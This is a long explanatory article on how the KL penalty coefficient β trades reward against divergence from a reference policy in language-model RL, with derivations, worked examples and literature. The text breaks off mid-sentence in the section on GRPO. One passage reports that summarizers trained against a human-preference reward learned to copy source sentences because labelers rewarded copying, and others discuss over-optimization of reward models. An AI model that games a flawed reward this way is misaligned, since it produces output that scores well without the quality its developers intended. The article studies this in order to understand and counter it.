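# How the KL penalty coefficient places a policy between imitating its reference and maximizing reward

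## What the KL penalty is and why it is used

The KL penalty is a term that developers subtract from the reward when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. It penalizes the model for departing from an earlier version of itself, and a coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty. The higher β is, the closer the trained model stays to the earlier one and the less strongly training pushes it toward whatever earns reward. "KL" stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback use such a penalty, according to Lambert's (2026) textbook of the same name.

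### Policy, reward, reference and divergence

In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns probabilities to actions. For a language model, the action is normally a whole response. The model writes a response y to a prompt x one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the product of the token probabilities is the probability of the response, π(y|x). The policy π is therefore a distribution over every response the model could give to a prompt.

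The reward r(x, y) is a single number for the whole response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's choices between responses. In mathematics or programming, a checker can supply the reward instead, returning 1 if the answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.

The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of a model, usually the one from which training starts. It receives no updates and only supplies probabilities for comparison. The comparison itself is the KL divergence:

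KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Practitioners also average the KL divergence over prompts. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.7, in probability.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible continuations, one cheerful and one neutral. The reference gives the cheerful one with probability 0.2 and the neutral one with probability 0.8. After some training the policy gives them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The cheerful continuation has become three times as likely and the neutral one half as likely, so

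KL = 0.6 · ln 3 + 0.4 · ln ½ = 0.659 − 0.277 = 0.382 nats.

The weights 0.6 and 0.4 come from the policy. With the two distributions swapped, the sum is 0.2 · ln ⅓ + 0.8 · ln 2 = 0.335, so KL is not strictly a distance, although practitioners often call it "KL distance". The version weighted by the policy is large when the policy favors responses that the reference almost never gives, and infinite when the policy gives a response to which the reference assigns probability zero. The penalty for dropping responses is much smaller. For example, a policy that always picks the cheerful continuation has a divergence of only ln 5 = 1.61 nats from the reference, while in the swapped direction the divergence would be infinite.

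### The penalized objective

Training with the penalty looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where the expectation is over responses from π. The coefficient β is the price, in units of reward, of one nat. Give the cheerful continuation a reward of 1 and the neutral one 0, and three policies compare as follows.

| Probability of the cheerful continuation | Expected reward | KL (nats) | Objective at β = 0.1 | at β = 0.5 | at β = 2 |
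|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (the reference) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.382 | 0.562 | 0.409 | −0.164 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.609 | 0.839 | 0.195 | −2.219 |

At β = 0.1, the always-cheerful policy scores highest of the three. At β = 0.5, the mixed policy scores highest, and the always-cheerful policy scores slightly below the reference. At β = 2, the reference scores highest. The best possible policy for a given β may not be among these three. It is exactly the reference reweighted by exp(r/β).

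As β grows without limit, the best policy approaches the reference. When β is close to zero, the best policy depends almost entirely on reward, and the penalty only breaks ties between policies with equal reward. At exactly zero, the penalty no longer breaks those ties. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that when the reward is a right-or-wrong check, a policy that always repeats one correct answer then scores the same as one that keeps the reference's full variety of correct answers.

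There is a second way to write the objective, and it is closer to what the software computes. Since KL is an average over the policy's own responses, one can move the penalty inside the average and give each sampled response a modified reward:

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

At β = 0.5, the mixed policy's cheerful continuation has a penalized reward of 1 − 0.5 · ln 3 = 0.451. Its neutral continuation has a penalized reward of 0 − 0.5 · ln ½ = +0.347, which includes a bonus because the policy produces it less often than the reference does. Weighted by 0.6 and 0.4, the two average to the 0.409 in the table. The log-ratio for a single response can be negative, even though KL, its average, is never negative.

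After sampling a response, the software computes the log-ratio by scoring the tokens under both models, subtracting the log-probabilities and adding up the differences. Some algorithms add the penalty to the training loss instead of the reward. One example is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against others to the same prompt.

### Where the objective came from

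The mathematics predates language models and comes from control theory, where the problem is to steer a noisy system at low cost. In *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (2005), Kappen showed that if the control cost has a certain relation to the noise, a logarithmic change of variables makes the nonlinear equation for the best control linear. Noise then plays the role of temperature in physics.

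In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov considers a system that moves between states with certain probabilities when left alone. A controller may rescale those probabilities, at a cost equal to the KL divergence of the new ones from the old. Todorov interprets this cost as an expected price: for each possible next state, the controller commits to paying the logarithm of the factor by which it has rescaled that state's probability. This is the same log-ratio that appears in the modified reward above, with the uncontrolled system in place of the reference policy. Todorov used this cost because it gives the best controls a closed form, not out of concern that the stated costs might be wrong.

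Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) raised that worry in *Sequence Tutor*, where they applied the method to recurrent neural networks that generate melodies and molecules. They trained a network on data, froze a copy, and then trained the network further to maximize task rewards, such as points for obeying rules of music theory, minus its divergence from the frozen copy. Their objective, E[r]/c − KL, becomes the one above when multiplied by c, with c as β. They argued that neither the rewards nor the data deserved full trust, because a melody can obey every rule and still be dull, and a network trained only on data produces music that wanders. Earlier systems had started from a pretrained network but let reinforcement learning overwrite what it had learned. With the penalty, the network kept what it had learned from data, and people rated its melodies as significantly more pleasing than those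 of the network trained on data alone.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the penalty from that work to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The reward came from a model trained on human labelers' choices of the best of four outputs. The tasks were to continue passages from books in a positive or vividly descriptive style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts.

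### Three purposes

Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty for three purposes. It helps to consider them separately because a task may need only some of them.

One is to act as an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and the penalty splits into two parts:

−β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β · (entropy of π) + β · E[log π_ref]

The first part, the entropy term, favors variety, and the second favors text that is likely under the reference. Jaques and colleagues also considered a version with only the second part, and its best policy is deterministic, always choosing the same next token in the same context. In the example with two continuations, at β = 0.5 and without the entropy term, cheerful scores 1 + 0.5 · ln 0.2 = 0.195 and neutral scores 0.5 · ln 0.8 = −0.112, so the best policy always chooses cheerful. With the entropy term restored, that policy still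 scores 0.195, but the mixed policy scores 0.409.

The penalty is also meant to keep the policy writing text that the reward model can score reliably. Ziegler and colleagues first trained their reward model on samples from the reference. If the policy's text becomes very different from those samples, a high score may mean little, because the reward model was not trained on anything like it. The team also used another remedy, collecting new labels on the current policy's output, which clearly helped in summarization.

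How much protection the penalty gives depends on where the reward goes wrong. The summarization runs had a penalty throughout, with β at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit, and still produced models that mostly copied. The models copied whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 84% of comparisons for news and 96% for Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The copied summaries were mostly accurate, but copying wasn't the notion of quality the team had wanted to teach. The reference model already copied some of the time, and a penalty on distance from the reference is probably a weak defense against a flaw the reference already has to some extent.

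The KL penalty can also be part of the task definition. In their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to reward positive or descriptive writing and relied on the KL term to keep the continuation coherent and on topic. In a controlled version of the task, they replaced the labelers with a sentiment classifier. They note that optimizing the classifier's score without constraint would lead to incoherent text. With the constraint, allowing more divergence raised the reward but made the samples less natural. A more accurate sentiment model would not have removed the need for the penalty here, because the reward never included coherence. For the human-judged tasks, the team varied β during training to hold the divergence at 10 nats for positive continuations and 6 nats for descriptive ones.

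The penalty's second purpose matters less when a program checks the answers. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, a 2026 course on training language models, describes these verifiable rewards as much less prone than reward models to over-optimization, in which the score rises but quality does not. Many recipes for such tasks leave the penalty out. However, even a very good checker does not remove the tie Dymetman describes between giving one correct answer and giving many.

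### Divergence from the reference and divergence from the sampler

Many training algorithms contain another restraint that resembles the KL penalty but limits only the size of each update. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues used, draws a batch of responses from the current policy, called the sampler, and then takes one or more gradient steps on that batch. PPO computes the ratio of each new probability to the sampler's and clips it, so once the ratio leaves a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction that would improve the objective, moving it further brings no gain. Clipping doesn't limit the sum of many updates, because the next batch comes from a new sampler and the comparison starts again.

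If we treat the band as a hard limit, the probability of the cheerful continuation can rise from 0.2 to 0.24 in the first update, and then to 0.288, 0.346, 0.415, 0.498 and 0.597. These six updates all stay inside the band, yet they move the policy about 0.38 nats from the reference, and the rule allows a seventh. The KL penalty, by contrast, applies to the whole displacement since the start. Lambert adds that PPO and GRPO often run with a single gradient step per batch, in which case the clipping never takes effect and, of the two restraints, only the penalty operates.

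The confusion gets worse when the limit on updates is itself a KL divergence. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, maximizes an expected signal minus β times a KL divergence. The formula is the same as above, but the anchor is the sampler and there is no frozen reference. The method addresses a mismatch between the sampler and the trainer in large systems that train agents. The machines generating responses often run a checkpoint several steps old, and their inference software computes slightly different probabilities from the trainer's even when the parameters are identical. Lambert's lecture describes a shift in 2026 toward controlling this kind of drift in long tool-using tasks, while several recipes drop the penalty on divergence from the reference.

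The label "KL regularization" in a paper, or "KL" in a training log, doesn't specify which policy the divergence is measured against. A policy can stay within 0.01 nats of its sampler at every step and still finish very far from where it began. Lambert notes that the reference may also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. The measured divergence then leaves out any movement before that checkpoint.

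### The decisions in setting β

Choosing β first requires knowing what policy a given value would produce if training worked perfectly. That depends on the size of the reward relative to β, so a setting such as 0.05 can't be interpreted without knowing the reward's scale. The next step is to measure how far the trained policy has moved from its reference and how close it is to the optimum for its β. If those measurements are reliable, they can help decide how much divergence to allow before higher scores stop meaning better responses, and whether to keep β fixed or adjust it during training to hold divergence at that level. For some tasks, the right choice may be no penalty at all. People who receive the finished model may be given a single KL figure, and they have to judge how much it reveals about whether the model still behaves like its reference.

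## What policy a given coefficient asks for

For any bounded reward and any β above zero, exactly one policy maximizes the penalized objective. Its probability for each response is the reference's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then divided by the total over all responses so that the probabilities sum to one. This policy is called the tilted optimum, π_β. A real training run may not reach it, but it is the target of the training.

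### The optimum and its proof

For a single prompt, let Z be the total that makes the probabilities sum to one:

Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms of the second line and solving for the reward gives r = β · log Z + β · log(π_β/π_ref). Substitute this into the modified reward that the software computes for each response, r − β · log(π/π_ref), and the reference cancels:

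r(y) − β · log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) = β · log Z − β · log( π(y)/π_β(y) )

Now average both sides over responses from π. The left side becomes the penalized objective, J(π), and the right side contains a second KL divergence, this time from the optimum:

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π_β)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so J can't exceed β · log Z, and only π_β reaches that value. Dymetman proves the result this way, and Zhang uses the same identity with the sampler in place of the reference.

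We can check this with the earlier example of a cheerful and a neutral continuation. At β = 0.5, Z is 0.2 · e² + 0.8 = 2.278, so the optimal policy gives the cheerful continuation with probability 1.478/2.278 = 0.649. Its score is 0.5 · ln 2.278 = 0.412. The mixed policy, which gives the cheerful continuation with probability 0.6, has a KL divergence of 0.005 nats from this optimum. Its score should therefore be lower by half of 0.005, which matches its actual score of 0.409.

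The identity holds for every policy, so even when a network can't represent π_β exactly, the best policy it can represent is the one with the smallest KL(π‖π_β). The identity doesn't guarantee that gradient steps will find that policy. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses the identity to justify comparing training methods by penalized reward, since at a fixed β a higher score always means a policy closer to the optimum.

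### β as a temperature

When we compare two responses, a and b, Z drops out. If a has the higher reward by Δ, then

π_β(a)/π_β(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) · exp(Δ/β)

A reward gap of Δ multiplies the reference's odds by exp(Δ/β). A gap of β multiplies them by 2.7, a gap of 3β by 20, and a gap of 10β by 22,000. In physics, the probability of a state with energy E at temperature T is proportional to exp(−E/T), and β plays the role of T. When β is high, the reference's odds stay almost the same, whereas when β is low, even small differences in reward change them greatly.

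Suppose the reference can give four responses to a prompt, with probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, so that better responses are rarer.

| | Reference | β = 4 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the response with reward 0 | 0.600 | 0.520 | 0.263 | 0.0003 |
| Reward 1 | 0.300 | 0.334 | 0.357 | 0.009 |
| Reward 2 | 0.090 | 0.128 | 0.292 | 0.140 |
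| Reward 3 | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 0.851 |
| Mean reward | 0.51 | 0.65 | 1.20 | 2.84 |
| Variance of reward | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| KL from the reference (nats) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 3.81 |

At β = 4, the full reward gap of 3 multiplies the odds of the best response over the worst by only 2.1, and the policy still looks much like the reference. At β = 1, the best response is almost nine times as likely as under the reference, but the reference gives it only 1% of the time, so the policy still gives it less than a tenth of the time. At β = 0.25, the same gap multiplies the odds by about 163,000, which is more than enough to reverse the reference's 60-to-1 odds in favor of the worst response.

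The formula reweights whole responses, but a language model generates one token at a time. Suppose the first token in the example decides between two openings, one leading to the responses worth 0 and 3 and the other to those worth 1 and 2. Under the reference, the first opening has probability 0.61 and an average reward of only 0.05, compared with 1.23 for the second. At β = 0.25, π_β still uses the first opening 85% of the time, because only that opening can lead to a reward of 3.

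Zhang points out that a penalized update for each token generally has a different target from the whole-response optimum. Such an update weights a token by its advantage, which is how much better than average the response turns out when the sampler finishes it after that token. With the reference as the sampler, the target of a single update at β = 0.25 would give the first opening a probability of about 1%. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) derives the whole-response optimum for sequences in which each token depends on a limited stretch of the preceding text. The optimum's next-token probabilities change with position even when the reference's don't, because they depend on the rewards that could still come from the remaining tokens.

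### How much reward another nat buys

In the example, lowering β from 4 to 1 raises mean reward by 0.56 and KL divergence by 0.36 nats, a gain of about 1.5 per nat. Lowering β from 1 to 0.25 raises mean reward by 1.64 and KL divergence by 3.43 nats, a gain of about 0.5 per nat. In both cases the gain per nat lies between the two values of β, as it does in general.

The derivation is easier with the inverse temperature, λ = 1/β. Z is then the average of exp(λr) under the reference, and differentiating its logarithm gives the mean reward of the tilted policy:

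d(log Z)/dλ = Σ_y π_ref(y) · r(y) · exp(λr(y)) / Z = E[r]

Differentiating again gives the variance of the reward under the tilted policy:

dE[r]/dλ = Var(r)

For the divergence, log(π_β/π_ref) = λr − log Z, so KL = λ · E[r] − log Z. Its derivative is E[r] + λ · Var(r) − E[r], and the two copies of E[r] cancel:

dKL/dλ = λ · Var(r)

Dividing the first rate by the second cancels the variance and gives dE[r]/dKL = 1/λ = β. The objective subtracts β units of reward for each nat of KL, and at the optimum β is also the reward gained from the last nat. In the example, raising λ from 1 to 1.1, which lowers β from 1 to 0.91, adds 0.087 to the mean reward and 0.092 to the KL, or 0.95 units of reward per nat.

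The reward variance determines how much a change in λ matters. At β = 1, the example's probability is spread over responses with quite different rewards, so a small change in λ changes the policy noticeably. At β = 0.25, most of the probability is already on the best response, so the variance is only 0.15 and the same change in λ raises the mean reward much less. The divergence can't exceed ln 100 = 4.61 nats however low β goes, because that is the divergence from the reference of a policy that always gives the best response.

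### A penalty and a limit lead to the same policies

Maximizing reward within a fixed limit on KL divergence gives the same policies as penalizing the divergence. Let k be the divergence of π_β, and take any other policy with a divergence of k or less. Since π_β has the highest penalized score and the other policy's penalty is no larger, the other policy can't have a higher expected reward. So π_β is also the best policy within a limit of k. As β falls, the divergence of the optimal policy rises continuously from zero to its maximum, so every limit in that range has a matching β.

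Mroueh (2024) writes the budgeted and penalized problems side by side in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. In the budgeted version, β is the Lagrange multiplier, the value that makes the divergence equal the budget. In the example, a budget of 0.38 nats and a coefficient of 1 produce the same policy. In practice, the developer must decide beforehand either how much divergence to allow, which sets the budget, or how much reward an additional nat must add to be worthwhile, which sets β. Solving the problem then determines the other quantity.

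The reward–KL frontier, the highest expected reward attainable at each divergence, therefore consists entirely of tilted optima. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that each KL budget has only one best policy and that a policy close to the frontier must be close to that optimum. If a policy stays within the budget and its expected reward is ε below the frontier, its KL divergence from the optimum is at most ε/β. For a shortfall of 0.05, the bound is 0.05 nats at β = 1 and 0.2 nats at β = 0.25. The bound loosens as β falls, so at very low coefficients two policies with nearly equal reward and divergence can still give quite different responses.

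With a single β, the policy's divergence from the reference varies by prompt and is generally larger where the reference's responses vary more in reward. Limiting the average divergence over prompts leads to the same policies as using a single β, but setting the same limit for every prompt would require a separate coefficient for each.

### The square-root law for normally distributed reward

If the rewards of the reference's responses follow a normal distribution, the whole frontier reduces to one formula. Let the mean be μ and the standard deviation σ. Tilting multiplies the density by exp(r/β), and completing the square in the exponent gives

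−(r − μ)²/(2σ²) + r/β = −(r − μ − σ²/β)²/(2σ²) + constant

This is the same bell curve, moved up by σ²/β. The variance stays at σ² for every β, so integrating dKL/dλ = λσ² from 0 to 1/β gives the divergence:

gain in mean reward = σ²/β

KL = σ²/(2β²)

gain = σ · √(2 · KL)

Halving β doubles the gain and quadruples the divergence. With σ = 1, β = 1 gives a gain of 1 at a divergence of 0.5 nats, β = 0.5 gives a gain of 2 at 2 nats, and β = 0.1 gives a gain of 10 at 50 nats. The last result shouldn't be taken literally, because it puts the policy's average reward ten standard deviations above the reference's, and the rewards of real responses don't follow a bell curve that far out.

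The square root is also a ceiling for policies that aren't tilted optima, so a better training algorithm can't exceed it. Since J(π) is at most β · log Z, when rewards are normally distributed under the reference, gain ≤ β · KL + σ²/(2β) for every policy and every β. Setting β = σ/√(2 · KL) gives the tightest bound, σ · √(2 · KL). Mroueh proves this ceiling for any reward that is sub-Gaussian under the reference, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ².

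The σ in the ceiling sometimes has to be larger than the standard deviation of the rewards. In the four-response example, the standard deviation is 0.70, which would put the ceiling on the gain at 0.61 for 0.38 nats and 1.93 for 3.81 nats, but the actual gains are 0.69 and 2.33. The gains exceed these ceilings because the rewards have a long tail on the high side. Setting σ to half the range of the rewards, here 1.5, is always large enough.

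If the reward has a heavier tail, the penalized objective may have no maximum. For example, if reward under the reference has an exponential tail with mean m, there is no maximum whenever β is m or less, because the normalizing constant Z is infinite. Capping the reward prevents this.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) lists as unexplained the finding that reward in some training runs rose roughly in proportion to √KL. The normal case suggests an explanation, since a run would trace such a curve if its reward had a roughly normal spread and it passed close to the tilted optima for steadily falling β. This explanation covers only the score being optimized, not whether the responses are better.

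### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

Korbak and colleagues argue that the formula for π_β is Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and π_β is the posterior, which updates the reference to account for the reward. Subtracting the highest reward from every reward puts exp(r/β) between 0 and 1, so it can be thought of as the probability that a judge accepts the response. π_β is then the distribution of the reference's responses, given that the judge accepted them.

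This lets us sample from π_β without any training. We draw a response from the reference and keep it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β); otherwise, we discard it and draw again. In the four-response example, this keeps 55% of draws at β = 4, 11% at β = 1 and 1.2% at β = 0.25. The coefficient sets how strongly the reward counts as evidence, since one unit of reward is equivalent to 1/β nats of log-likelihood.

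Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty belongs in the objective. If one response scores highest, the policy that maximizes reward alone gives only that response, even when the reward is perfect and training has explored everything. They consider this a flaw in the objective, because a language model is meant to represent a distribution over text. They also point to generative distributional control, which minimizes a divergence from a target distribution and gets comparable results, though it is not reinforcement learning.

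The Bayesian reading is probably most useful for separating two kinds of failure. The target may be wrong because the reward or β doesn't express what the developers want, and more training can't fix that. Training may also fail to reach the target, a problem that lowering β can't fix. Korbak and colleagues concede, however, that their reading offers little help in choosing hyperparameters. Bayes' rule combines a prior with evidence, but someone still has to decide how much a unit of reward should count.

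When the argument appeared as an online essay, some readers objected that people often don't want a distribution. Someone who asks for the shortest path through a maze wants that path, not a sample of fairly short ones. These readers thought that staying close to web text would be an odd way to get variety, and that a developer who wants ten varied answers should reward variety directly, for example by asking for a solution given that the previous attempts failed.

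One reply in the essay's defense was that nobody has a perfect reward, and a good Bayesian wouldn't trust a reward model blindly. The paper adds that even when only one output matters, a full distribution lets people measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often poor. The first reply is stronger, but it defends the penalty as protection against a faulty reward and doesn't settle whether variety is valuable in itself.

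Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) shows that penalized control matches exact Bayesian inference when the outcome of each action is certain, as it is when a model only appends tokens to its own text. The match is only approximate when outcomes depend partly on chance, as they do when a model queries a search engine or talks with a person over several steps.

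Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a gamble that pays 3 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and the reference chooses each half the time. Conditioning on success at β = 0.25 selects the gamble with probability 0.997, because it also raises the probability that the gamble pays off. Under the penalized objective, the agent controls only its own choice, so the optimal policy weights each action by its average reward and selects the safe one with probability 0.94. When an agent's outcomes depend partly on chance, multiplying the probability of each whole episode by exp(r/β) therefore doesn't give the optimal policy.

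An uncertain reward causes the same optimism. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that the Bayesian reading replaces an uncertain reward with β · log E[exp(r/β)], which is never below the average reward. At β = 0.25, a response equally likely to be worth 0 or 2 counts as 1.83, although its average is 1. Taken literally, the reading favors responses of uncertain quality, while people often want the penalty to make the policy cautious about them. Training on the average score avoids this optimism.

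### When the target itself has nearly one mode

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that common settings specify a target policy that concentrates on a few responses where the reference had many, so even perfect training would produce this mode collapse. For example, suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β = 0.001, which the paper describes as commonly used, the target policy makes the higher-reward response exp(100), or about 10⁴³, times as likely as the other.

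The four-response example behaves as predicted only once β is well below the reward gaps. At β = 1, the target is more evenly spread than the reference. The best response passes 95% probability at β of about 0.19 and reaches 99.96% at β = 0.1. Two responses are equally likely when β equals their reward gap divided by the logarithm of their reference odds. For the responses worth 2 and 3, this is 1/ln 9 = 0.46, and below that value the rarer, better response is more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation with two good regions, where it predicted a switch in preference at β = 0.132. The preference switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

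*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof shows that, for any β above zero, the optimum gives some probability to every response the reference can produce. But that probability may be far too small to matter. At β = 0.05, the worst response in the example has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁵, so in practice it will never be sampled.

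If the response worth 3 really is much better than the one worth 2, concentrating on it is appropriate. But if the gap is noise in a reward model, the target discards a good response for no reason. The figure of 10⁴³ also assumes equal reference probabilities, which long responses rarely have. Two 500-token responses whose log-probabilities differ by an average of 0.2 nats per token differ by 100 nats in total, enough to cancel the reward gap if the reference favors the lower-reward response.

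If the last three responses in the example all count as correct and earn 1, their odds stay at 30 to 9 to 1 for every β. Lowering β removes the wrong response but doesn't make a rare correct answer any more likely relative to a common one. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output a random integer, 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either. Across values of β from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already preferred.

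That result only partly supports their argument. When answers 1 and 2 earn equal rewards, the target policy keeps the reference's odds between them, so a run that stops producing one of them has probably overshot its target. The skewed target explains why 1 was usually the answer that remained, but the training process must have helped make the other answer disappear.

Reversing the penalty to KL(π_ref‖π) doesn't reliably preserve variety, though many people expect it to. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimal policy under the reversed penalty is proportional to π_ref/(Λ − r), where Λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward. In the four-response example at β = 0.25, this policy puts 89% of its probability on the best response, compared with 85% under the usual penalty.

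They propose changing the reward instead. Their method sets a threshold for a good response, uses the good response that is most probable under the reference as an anchor, and adjusts the rewards of the other good responses so that all have the same probability in the target. With a threshold of 2 and β = 0.25, the example's two best responses each have a probability of 48%. Mean reward falls from 2.84 to 2.45 because the method treats all responses above the threshold as equally good.

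In the integer task, many runs with the adjusted reward produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The evidence from open-ended chat is less clear. After ordinary training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average number of distinct kinds of answer went from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and 3.88 with another, both within the margin of error. The adjusted reward gave 4.14 with the usual penalty and 4.62 with the reversed one. A separate measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19 under ordinary training, and the adjusted reward didn't restore it.

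## Putting the reward and the coefficient on the same scale

The formula for the tilted optimum depends on the reward and the coefficient only through their ratio, r/β. Multiplying both by ten multiplies every policy's penalized score by ten, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Multiplying only the rewards by ten therefore changes the optimum in the same way as dividing β by ten. In the example with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, β = 1 gave the best response a probability of 9%. With rewards of 0, 10, 20 and 30, β = 1 would give it 99.96%, the same as β = 0.1 gives with the original rewards.

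Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the optimal policy. Adding b multiplies both exp(r/β) and Z by exp(b/β), so the factor cancels. The constant can differ between prompts. Song and Zhu (2026) use this in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, where they split the reward for an agent's next step into parts. The part that depends only on the agent's current state drops out of the optimum. Likewise, a prompt whose responses all score high moves the policy no further from the reference than a prompt whose responses all score low, if the gaps between scores are the same.

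Shifting the reward model's scores does matter if some responses get a fixed score instead. Ziegler and colleagues gave −1 to any summary without a line break near its end. Since the average score under the reference was 0, at β = 0.1 the target reduced such a summary's probability relative to an average-scoring one by a factor of 22,000. If the average had been 5, the same −1 would have been six units below it instead of one.

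### Why scale seems harmless without a penalty

Without a KL penalty, the reward's scale mostly doesn't matter when training with Adam. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies both quantities by ten, so the step stays the same, apart from the effects of a tiny constant in the denominator and any cap on the gradient's size.

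With a KL penalty, the gradient is the reward's gradient minus β times the divergence's gradient. Suppose that, for some parameter, the reward's gradient is 0.5 and the divergence's is 2. At β = 0.1, the total is 0.5 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.3. If the rewards are ten times as large, the total is 5 − 0.1 × 2 = 4.8. This is ten times 0.48, the total for the original rewards at β = 0.01. Adam removes the factor of ten but not the change in the balance between the two terms.

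Any other term in the objective needs rescaling by the same factor. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, adds the log-likelihood of pretraining text to the objective with a weight of 27.8. Multiplying the reward and β by ten would preserve the optimum only if that weight also rose to 278.

Adam cancels a factor that multiplies the rewards only if the factor is the same for all prompts. If the rewards for one kind of prompt are ten times as spread out as those for another, the first kind dominates the updates even at β = 0.

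### What one unit of reward means

The unit of reward usually comes from the loss used to train the reward model. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, that loss is −log σ(r_w − r_l), where σ is the logistic function. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) and the InstructGPT paper both use it, and the InstructGPT paper interprets the difference in reward as the log odds that a labeler prefers one response to the other. A gap of 1 means the labeler prefers the higher-reward response 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

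In this unit, when β = 1, the target multiplies the reference's odds between two responses by the labelers' odds. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, it multiplies them by the labelers' odds raised to the 50th power. If labelers prefer one response to another 73% of the time, the target multiplies the reference's odds in favor of that response by exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹.

The unit also depends on how consistent the labelers are and how the reward model was fitted. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, each labeler would have chosen the better response with probability 0.84, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.6. More consistent labelers would produce larger gaps between the same responses, and the same β would then penalize the policy less relative to the reward. The loss doesn't determine the zero point, so the InstructGPT team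 added a constant that gave human demonstrations an average score of 0, which has no effect on the target.

Ziegler and colleagues started from a similar loss but normalized the reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the reference. In online training they refitted the reward model 19 times, each time from a new random output layer, and normalizing kept its scale the same. With their β of 0.1, the penalty for each nat of KL divergence is therefore a tenth of a standard deviation of reward. However, that standard deviation is measured across both prompts and responses, and differences in average reward between prompts don't affect the optimal policy. If half the variance came from those differences, the standard deviation among responses to a single prompt would be 0.71, and the penalty per nat would be 14% of that.

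Other teams normalize during training. *Llama 2* (2023), on Meta's chat models, whitens the reward (subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation), partly to balance it against the KL penalty. When the mean and standard deviation come from the current policy's responses, the reward's unit changes as the policy does. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) avoids this by estimating them once for each reward component and then freezing them. But standardizing the components doesn't standardize their sum. For example, four uncorrelated components, each with a weight of 1, add up to a reward with a standard deviation of 2, so β is half as strong as it would be against a single component.

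Changing β can't undo a nonlinear transformation of the reward. Before whitening, the Llama 2 team converted its scores from a 0-to-1 scale back to log odds. Scores of 0.50 and 0.54 are 0.04 apart on the original scale, as are 0.95 and 0.99, but in log odds the first gap is 0.16 and the second is 1.65. Squashing the reward into a bounded range makes the penalty relatively stronger near the ends of the range. Clipping gives all responses above the cap the same reward, so the target keeps the reference's odds between them.

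A bounded reward also limits how far the target can move, since it can't multiply any odds by more than exp(range/β). Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained models on feedback from another language model. In one variant, that model rated each response from 1 to 10, and the team rescaled the rating to lie between −1 and 1. Their objective has an unusual form:

(1 − β) · E[r] − β · KL

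Dividing the objective by 1 − β doesn't change the optimum and gives a standard coefficient of β/(1 − β). The paper's value of 0.05 becomes 0.053, a negligible difference, but a value of 0.5 would become 1. The paper gives the same 0.05 for its reinforcement learning in general, but its other variants use a reward model trained with the pairwise loss, and those rewards have a different unit and no fixed bounds.

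### What dividing by the group's standard deviation does

GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation, s. The result, called the advantage, replaces the reward. In the usual version, the KL penalty is a separate term that isn't divided by s. With a large group, GRPO therefore increases

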